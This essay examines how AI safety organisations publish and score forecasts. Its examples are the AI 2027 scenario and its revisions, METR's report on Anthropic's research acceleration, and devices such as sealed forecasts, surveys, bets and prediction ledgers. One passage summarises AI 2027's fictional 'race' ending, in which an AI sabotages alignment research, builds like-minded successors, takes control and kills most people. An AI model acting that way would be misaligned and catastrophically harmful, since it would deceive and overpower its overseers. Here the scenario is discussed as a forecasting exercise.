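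Sacks fears the opposite, that gloom about AI will slow America down, as Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports. Events in September 2026 give him some support. Amodei, who expects very powerful AI soon, called on companies to slow development, and Altman and Musk backed the idea. President Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated. So people who expect powerful AI soon may want to speed up or slow down, depending on how dangerous they think it is and whether they trust their rivals to slow down too.

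The leading companies are unlikely to learn much from a safety organisation's forecast, because they have seen their own unreleased models. The forecast could matter more to a government that had not been paying attention. An organisation worried about this could publish its recommended policy with the forecast, so that readers don't see a short timeline without the case for caution.

Withholding only the alarming forecasts would not work for long. Suppose an organisation publishes its timeline whenever the median is more than ten years away and otherwise says nothing. Once outsiders notice the pattern, they will treat its silence as a forecast of less than ten years. An organisation that wants to keep short timelines secret has to keep long ones secret too, and then it can't calm anyone who is racing because they wrongly believe AGI is close.

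A forecast can change people's behaviour and so affect whether it comes true. In reply to lc, the commenter Adam B suggested that a concrete date might lead people to start working on AI safety, work harder or stop making AI more capable. The forecast might then turn out wrong, but Adam B called this "a small price to pay" compared with everyone being dead.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 would be 40% if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points of published risk prompt precautions that lower the true risk by 2.5 points. If the organisation publishes 40%, the true risk falls to 30% and the forecast is too high. If it publishes 32%, the true risk falls by 8 points to 32%, matching the forecast. If publishing instead fuels a race, so that the risk starts at 30% and rises by 2.5 points for every 10 points published,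 the accurate forecast is 40%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found a similar result for people who forecast share prices, which respond to the forecasts. Honest forecasting is still possible if everyone takes this response into account. Analysts can learn how large the response is because financial markets react to thousands of forecasts a year. But nobody has comparable data on warnings about AI, and the 2.5-point figure in the example is invented.

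Most forecasts by safety organisations probably have little effect on the outcomes they predict. A small non-profit's 60% forecast for a benchmark score in December is unlikely to affect how a company trains its next model. The main exceptions are prominent warnings of catastrophe, and for those a false alarm that leads to useful precautions is better than an accurate forecast of disaster.

### Confidential information

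Confidentiality is the best documented of these other reasons for silence, because companies restrict what outsiders may publish. For example, METR's 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving was published with much of the most informative evidence redacted. An evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement may lose its access, and then it can't warn anyone about the next model.

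A forecast can reveal private information even if it contains no data. Suppose an evaluator publicly gives a 40% chance that AI will pass a certain hacking test by the end of the year. It then spends a month inside a company and raises its forecast to 80%. This multiplies the odds of a pass by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Readers can conclude that the evaluator probably saw strong evidence there that AI will pass, and competitors may be able to guess what it was.

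Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish some forecasts, but only on questions where an organisation has private information. An evaluator that can't comment on one company's next model can still forecast next year's regulation, the price of computing power or the results of tests on models that are already public. Most safety organisations have no access to company secrets, so confidentiality can't explain why they don't publish forecasts.

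## AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of a safety organisation forecasting in public. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. Since then, a critic has found mistakes in the model behind it, and newspapers have reported that its authors were backing down. The authors have also graded their own predictions and changed their dates several times. They moved their forecasts later because progress in 2025 was slower than they had predicted. In November 2026 they returned to 2027 because they had underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research.

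### The scenario and its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 and 2026 its AI systems get better at coding and start speeding up its research. Early in 2027 they can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the weights of its best model, the numbers that would let anyone with enough chips run it. Each generation of AI then helps build the next. Within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

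The story splits when OpenBrain's staff notice that its AI seems to be sabotaging research on aligning it, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI builds successors that share its goals, comes to run almost everything, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and ends up with a system that does what people want, although nobody can be sure of this at the time.

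Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wrote a second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't think of plausible politics for it. Lifland thought this was worth knowing, and giving only a probability wouldn't have led to this kind of discovery.

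The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story until the vote, so they don't make the early predictions harder to check. AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. It also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year and a leading company worth $500 billion by June. Other details were never likely to come true. For example, Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

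AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, not for their median estimate. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work began in early 2024. It moved later while the group was writing, but they kept the original dates partly because, Lifland said, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025, the authors added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely single year.

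### Who read it

AI 2027 reached people who don't normally read forecasts by small non-profits. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. The AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario in a comment that the authors put on their site. Nine months after publication, several national newspapers reported that the authors had changed their forecast dates.

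This is good evidence that the scenario got attention, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision by Vance or any other official.

The numbers probably weren't the main reason for the attention either. Lifland said that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. He also thought that Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, was probably a very large contributor to AI 2027's success, though he spent much less time on it than the other authors. An organisation that posts a list of probabilities on its website shouldn't expect similar attention.

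### titotal's critique

AI 2027 supports its dates with a separately published model, which the pseudonymous critic titotal examined in detail in mid-2025. One version of the model extended METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, to estimate when AI could take over the coding in AI research.

The forecast depended heavily on whether the horizon doubles at a steady rate or an increasing one. If it starts at one hour and doubles every five months, it reaches 128 hours after seven doublings, or 35 months. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches 128 hours in 26 months. The second curve also passes every finite horizon within 50 months, because 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 50. That limit is the same whether the horizon starts at a minute or a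 day, so choosing this curve largely determines the date.

titotal objected that no data supported the accelerating curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they would have liked more evidence but had to model the future without it. They thought that AI able to do a 100-year task would need little improvement to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten is hard. Lifland had given the accelerating curve a 45% chance. Without it, he said, AI able to take over the coding by the end of 2027 became significantly less likely, but still had more than a 10% chance under their other assumptions.

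The authors also conceded that a graph they had promoted on Twitter did not closely match a typical run of their model. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and accepted that two parts of the model were inconsistent with each other. They apologised for changing the published model without announcing it, and paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people who find errors. Lifland at first said the criticisms wouldn't move the group's median much, then added that they plausibly would. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

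One reader of this exchange had a more basic complaint, that the technical details were free parameters the authors had adjusted to fit their intuitions. Another defended the model as a check that the authors' general picture didn't contradict known trends, not as the source of that picture. The second description seems fairer, but the model didn't look that way to someone who saw only the graph. Lifland had considered adding a prominent warning that the model relied on many guesses, but hesitated because people new to the subject might then dismiss it altogether. The warning would still have been worth adding, since people who discover the guesses for themselves are likely to dismiss the authors' other claims as well as the model.

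### The "delay" of January 2026

In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group complained, among other things, that reporters had compared its old mode with its new medians.

The complaint was fair, but the dates had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two and a half years later than at publication, and Lifland's was about four years later. Measured from 2027 rather than from his median at publication, Kokotajlo's change looks about a year longer. The newspapers got the direction right, but they exaggerated Kokotajlo's change and wrongly implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027.

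The group's website had made the mistake easier to make by displaying the date the model produced when every setting was at its median. AI Futures Project explained that this date can differ significantly from the median date. Suppose AGI requires two steps, each of which is equally likely to take one, two or ten years. The median for each step is two years, so median settings give a total of four years. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less, and the median total is 11 years.

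### Grading and revising

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. They calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, so that 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

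AI 2027's authors estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% after more data came in. The best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, about a fifth of the way from the starting score of 72% to the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, including the prediction of AI assistants that few people would use.

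The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged. Averaging within categories of prediction first gave between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which made them look worse. The choice changes the implied date of superintelligence, which arrives 33 months after publication in the scenario. At 84% of the scenario's pace, it would take about 39 months and arrive in July 2028. At 58%, it would take 57 months and arrive in January 2030.

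The misleading graph also affects how accurate the forecast looks. By early 2026, time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. The forecast therefore looks almost perfect or far too fast, depending on which baseline is used. The authors reported both numbers, and anyone who relied on the graph can fairly judge the forecast by the lower one.

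Their later revisions concern three different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather replace all its researchers with AI than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who have no AI.
- **AGI:** AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

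The table combines figures from the group's posts. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability, and the pace figures are joint estimates.

| Published | Subject | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
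| February 2026 | Pace relative to *AI 2027* | 65% | 65% |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Pace relative to *AI 2027* | 75% | 75% |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Pace relative to *AI 2027* | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
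| November 2026 | AGI before 2028 | 35–65% across all authors | 35–65% across all authors |

The April revision came less than three months after newspapers reported a delay. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, mainly that time horizons were growing faster than expected. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With the horizon doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His judgement may have been good, but readers can easily assume that the new date came only from new measurements.

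For August the group added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would require a 20-fold speedup, and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

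Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have given November 2027. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that growth was slower. This deference moved part of the forecast in what now looks like the wrong direction and made the authors' forecasts less independent than they seemed, although averaging with well-informed colleagues is usually wise.

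### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision was mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. For that assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models.

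METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index gave METR a central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, and that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

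Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, but the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

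METR compensated where it could. It had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Readers therefore have some reason to trust METR's judgement, but they still have to take its word.

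A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product, tripling it without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

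This gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raises it to about ten because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings meant AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance, even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but they reasonably concluded that something was wrong with the model. They looked for the cause but couldn't firmly identify it.

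The error may be smaller than it looks, because the model was scored against METR's estimate, which is itself uncertain. The acceleration appears to be 1.4 times when all developers' models are included. If that is the true figure and AI is responsible for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3 times.

The evidence was not entirely new. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, was surprised that so many people were surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. AI companies had been saying that progress was speeding up, but independent forecasters had discounted this, perhaps because the companies had an interest in saying it.

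### The November forecast

After METR's report, all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Most of their methods simply extended a recent trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Another method reused the model that had just failed. The authors ran it with many different settings, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and checked when those runs produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median date was February 2027. This is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, but it works well only if the model's structure is right. The runs they kept used settings that they had thought unlikely in August, and those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons.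 The other methods offer little independent support, because most of them rely on the same year of data from one company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. The forecasters had published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their post might contain errors. That seems reasonable, since errors can be corrected later and a late warning may be useless, but it means the newest forecast is also the least tested.

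The forecast will be hard to score. No company will actually have to choose between its AI systems and a team of the best human researchers, so somebody will have to judge which it would prefer, probably from confidential data. Its authors also want the industry to pause, and if it does, the condition attached to their forecast won't be met. The question of whether AGI arrives before 2028 has a clearer deadline, but the answer will be only weak evidence of which author forecasts better. If one says 65% and another 35%, either outcome favours one of them by less than 2 to 1.

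### What the authors gained and gave up

AI 2027 has a respectable but mixed record on accuracy so far. It predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, though it was probably closer than a forecast of little change would have been. Its authors then moved their dates later, and progress turned out to be faster than they expected. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, the January 2026 revision will have made the forecast less accurate by responding to a slow year. If it doesn't, the November update will look like an overreaction to one report.

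The changes of direction in the group's forecasts count slightly in its favour. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16, so Lifland was probably updating too slowly. Since then the median has moved later twice and earlier again. The group also moved its dates later in 2025 even though this weakened its case for urgent action, which is some evidence that its policy aims don't determine its forecasts.

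Publication helped correct errors. titotal could find mistakes in the model only because it was public, and the authors then acknowledged several of them and changed their forecasts. When the model failed in November 2026, readers could see by how much, because the authors had published its probabilities in August. They reported the failure themselves at the top of their post. But they also wrote the questions, chose how to average the results and did the grading. It would be better if somebody else chose the averaging method and did the grading.

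Correcting a model doesn't always make its forecasts more accurate. The fixes made in mid-2025 contributed to Lifland's later dates, which now look too late. It was still right to make them, because an error that happens to move a forecast closer to the truth is no more reliable than any other error.

The effect on the authors' reputation is harder to judge. They got embarrassing headlines in January, much as the lose-lose argument would predict, but in November people who follow AI closely still treated their next forecast as important news. Kokotajlo had already benefited from a less detailed scenario he wrote in 2021. It correctly anticipated controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, and the authors cited it in 2025 as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. Nobody has measured whether officials or the general public trust the group more or less than before publication.

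*AI 2027* probably took three to four person-years of work. Lifland worked on it for over a year, Kokotajlo for much of that time and Thomas Larsen for about nine months, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. They scrapped one complete draft and started again, and used about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Keeping the forecasts up to date takes further time. The group delayed its second quarterly update of 2026 until August, partly because staff were finishing a proposal for regulation and *AI 2040*, a plan for managing the arrival of advanced AI.

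Nobody can observe what the same people would otherwise have done. Larsen had done safety research at MIRI and founded a policy group in Washington, and Lifland had worked on making AI systems more robust. Three or four more years of that work might have produced something more valuable than a scenario the vice president read, or just a few papers that hardly anyone noticed.

The case is also a poor guide to how a typical safety organisation would fare. People study *AI 2027* because it became famous, which leaves out the forecasts that nobody read. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, Kokotajlo had already written a successful scenario, and a popular blogger volunteered to rewrite the text. The group may well have a comparative advantage in forecasting. A laboratory whose staff have spent ten years studying the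 internal workings of neural networks would give up more research to write such a scenario, and would probably get fewer readers.

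## Arrangements between silence and full publication

Few safety organisations can spend several person-years on a public scenario, as the AI Futures Project did. An organisation can do much less and still give outsiders something to check. The table compares six less demanding arrangements by the staff time they take, what outsiders can verify, how well they protect sensitive information, and how easily the organisation could hide its failures.

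| Arrangement | Staff time | What outsiders can verify | Protection of sensitive content | Room to hide failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only the scores | Low | Almost nothing | Strong | Large |
| Seal forecasts and reveal them later | Low | Everything, but only after the reveal | Strong until the reveal | Large, unless the organisation lists every seal |
| Let named staff forecast | Very low | Each person's record | Weak | Moderate |
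| Answer an outside survey | Very low | Scores, if the organiser names participants | Good | Small |
| Forecast the organisation's own research | Low to moderate | Most of it | Weak | Moderate |
| Bet against critics | High for each question | The terms and the result | Weak | Small, except for bets it declined |

### Publishing only the scores

Open Philanthropy is the best example of an organisation that publishes its scores but not its forecasts. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can add a few predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. The person who made a prediction usually marks it true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

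*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predicted events happened. Somebody who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

That small advantage came with good calibration but weak discrimination. Staff knew roughly how confident to be, but were not very good at telling which grants would meet their targets. Prieto put the value of their discrimination at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. Subtracting this from 0.25 gives 0.213, so imperfect calibration accounted for only about 0.004 of their score. Untrained first-year participants in a large geopolitical tournament scored about 0.21 on the same scale, though on different questions. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto thought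 that better discrimination would take much more time per forecast and was unsure whether it would be worth the effort.

The clearest fault was in predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of them, but if five came true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A forecaster whose predictions in this range come true 95% of the time would get five or fewer of eight right less than 1% of the time. Staff who want a grant approved also have a reason to sound confident about it.

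Outsiders have to take nearly all of this on trust. Prieto warned that people were usually scoring their own predictions, and that the scored predictions weren't a random sample. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. If those averaged a score of 0.30, the whole set would score 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. There is no particular reason to expect this, because many were waiting for a grant renewal, but readers can't rule it out.

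The funder, now Coefficient Giving, still has its grantmakers forecast internally. Its page on the practice refers readers to the 2022 review for accuracy figures. An organisation that reports its scores whenever it likes can wait for a good year, so it should commit to a date for each report and state how many forecasts are overdue.

### Sealing forecasts

An organisation can also prove later that it made a forecast today without showing it to anyone now. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find a second file that matches it. The steps are:

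1. Write the question, the probability, the deadline and the test of truth in a file, and add a long random string.
2. Run the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
3. Post the resulting string somewhere that records the date and that the organisation can't edit.
4. After the deadline, publish the file, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a competitor who knew the wording of the question could hash a version for each of the 99 whole percentages between 0 and 100 and see which one matched.

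Sealing makes it easy to cheat in a different way. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and an organisation could seal all of them and later reveal only the set that was entirely correct. Less deliberately, it could seal 20 honest forecasts and fail to reveal the ones that turned out wrong. Checking the hash would not detect either problem, because a hash proves that a file existed on a certain date but not how many other files existed.

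To prevent selective disclosure of sealed forecasts, an organisation can publish a numbered list of questions, with one seal per question and a date for opening each. Readers can then count any seal that stays closed as a failure. The organisation can also put all its forecasts for the year in a single file with a single hash, so that it has to reveal everything or nothing.

A trusted third party, such as an auditor or a university, can replace a hash. It could hold the forecasts, confirm that the list is complete, and publish a score even if some questions have to stay secret forever. It could also reject vague wording in advance, which a hash can't do. But an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may need the company's permission to show anyone the forecasts.

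Sealing a forecast suits organisations that fear starting a race or revealing what they saw inside a company. It works much less well for organisations that want to warn people, because nobody can act on a forecast they can't read.

### Named staff and outside surveys

Letting staff forecast under their own names takes an organisation almost no effort, and it preserves real disagreement that an average would hide. An official forecast can misrepresent what staff believe. Anthropic has published an official date for very powerful AI, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noted in late 2025 that only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, were known to have timelines that short.

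Headlines rarely distinguish a staff member's forecast from the employer's. In November 2026 Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, told the non-profit Palisade Research that AI would match or surpass top human experts in nearly every field by the end of 2027. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026) named Anthropic in its headline, but not Lin. The report gave no probability, and it described the date as about 1.3 years away, which would be March 2028 counting from the interview, not the end of 2027. A forecast that a staff member gives in an interview can easily be prominent but hard to score.

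If three bold people at a 30-person organisation publish forecasts and 27 cautious ones don't, outsiders will get a distorted picture of what the staff think. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to some company researchers it respected repeating their short timelines, publicly and in private, but readers can check only the public statements. An organisation could reduce the distortion by asking all its staff the same questions, publishing the answers of those who consent, and stating how many declined.

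An outside survey is better protection against selective reporting, because somebody else writes the questions and keeps the answers. Staff need perhaps an hour or two to take part. The organiser bears most of the cost, which can be low. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that copies grant records, lists a $7,275 contract for writing questions about AI progress in 2025. In that year's AI Digest survey, people who were worried about AI made fairly accurate forecasts, which shows that the format works.

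Most surveys pool their answers. If five people from one lab take part anonymously, outsiders learn nothing about the lab, so the organiser has to tag the lab's staff as a group or let them publish their own scores. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) did something close to this in March 2025, when it collected forecasts about aid spending from its own research staff, 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters and Metaculus. A safety organisation that did the same would learn where its staff disagree with outsiders, and those disagreements make a record informative.

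### Forecasting the organisation's own research

A survey will probably not ask about the subject a lab knows best, so the lab can write those questions itself. For example, researchers who have built a tool for detecting deception could publish a forecast of a 65% chance that the tool will catch at least eight in ten planted lies in the next major open-weight model, within three months of the model's release. They have to define success for the experiment anyway, so the forecast adds little work.

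Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, has published a short-term forecast alongside a longer-term one. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on programming jobs that take a person years or even decades, if the jobs were fairly hard but easy to check and needed few new ideas. He also raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Readers can soon check the programming forecast, and the result will give them some evidence of how well he understands the subject of the longer-term one.

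A lab that forecasts the results of its own experiments can keep adjusting its tool until the forecast comes true, or choose questions whose answers it nearly knows. Asking a few outsiders to forecast the same result would expose easy questions, because everybody would give the same answer. If a forecast would reveal an unpublished method to competitors, the lab may have to seal the forecast.

A lab has to publish more forecasts to produce the same amount of evidence if those forecasts are conditional. If it publishes ten of the form "if a company gives us access, we will find this flaw", and companies grant access half the time, it can score only about five.

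### Bets

A bet has an advantage over all these arrangements because an opponent who stands to lose will object to vague wording before the event and remember the result afterwards. But finding something to bet on can take a long time, as Christiano and Yudkowsky's attempt shows.

In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Christiano gave two reasons why good bets are rare, besides his worry that a loss attracts more attention than a win. Anyone who tries to agree terms reasonably quickly knows there are probably good objections to their position that they haven't noticed. Bets also suffer from adverse selection, because the people most eager to accept an offer often know something the other side doesn't. Jotto999 added that both sides have to find a question they consider relevant and can define, agree on odds and stakes, accept the risk of losing money and some pride, and trust each other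 to pay.

An ordinary bet also reveals less than a published probability. If two people bet at odds that imply a 12% chance, spectators learn only that one bettor puts the chance above 12% and the other puts it below. The higher estimate could be 13% or 90%. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this by publishing both of their numbers and staking credibility on the difference.

Donors to non-profits may also not want their money bet on a benchmark score. Staff can instead bet small sums of their own, or the loser can give to a charity the winner chooses. Negotiating one bet may take as long as publishing ten forecasts, so bets make most sense when an organisation sharply disagrees with a particular critic. If the critic declines a clear and fair offer, that is also mildly informative.

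### Records that other people keep

If an organisation or public figure doesn't define a prediction, someone else may define it for them. The AI Forecast Ledger, which had listed 11 prominent predictions about AI by September 2026, does this fairly carefully. It states how it grades each claim, archives the evidence and has two AI models check the verdict independently.

The ledger sometimes grades a different claim from the one a person made. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is good evidence against his career advice, but it doesn't show whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

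The ledger also lists the AI gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, who had given it only a 16% chance. His Brier score on the question was 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50%. A ledger that records only hits and misses can't show how poorly this forecast scored.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 predictions by Cotra, Shulman and Aschenbrenner, and uses AI to help grade them. Its entries on Cotra are useful because they show her old forecast, her new one and the reason for the change in one place. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete programming tasks that take people 24 hours. One model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

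Other entries are much weaker. Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The index marks this as confirmed, but it counts more than $270 billion of cloud-computing revenue, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Cotra's statement that no major lab has set a numerical commitment for future alignment work describes the present, but the index scores it as a prediction.

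Forethought, a non-profit that researches the transition to advanced AI, has proposed using AI to track reliability on a much larger scale, so that people could look up how a public figure's earlier claims had turned out. The organisations covered would not have to spend any time on this. But AI can only grade what people wrote, and judging by the two existing ledgers, the hard part seems to be deciding what a vague statement committed its author to.

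### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

Greenblatt attempted this for the field's most important corporate forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

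Anthropic had not been consistent about how likely this was. A company blog post said "we expect" but cited an essay by Amodei that said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The formal submission said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%. If the prediction fails, the likelihood ratio will favour his own 6% forecast by about 1.9 to 1 if Anthropic meant 50%, but by only 1.25 to 1 if it meant 25%.

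He then argued that powerful AI would have to be able to automate virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he argued, the prediction will have failed.

He also worked out what should happen along the way, so that people could check the forecast sooner. *AI 2027* reaches a similar level of AI in September 2027, 27 months after the point in its story that he thought matched the real October 2025. Reaching that level by March 2027 means fitting those 27 months into about 17. On this compressed schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. It automates all their work by December and all AI research by February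 2027.

Greenblatt himself expected engineers to be only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He also said in advance that if events matched the compressed schedule until June, he would raise his 6% probability to about 15%. This is more useful than a single forecast because readers can check both whether he was right and whether he revised his forecast as promised. The main limitation is that he wrote the milestones himself, so although he invited corrections, Anthropic could still say it had expected something else.

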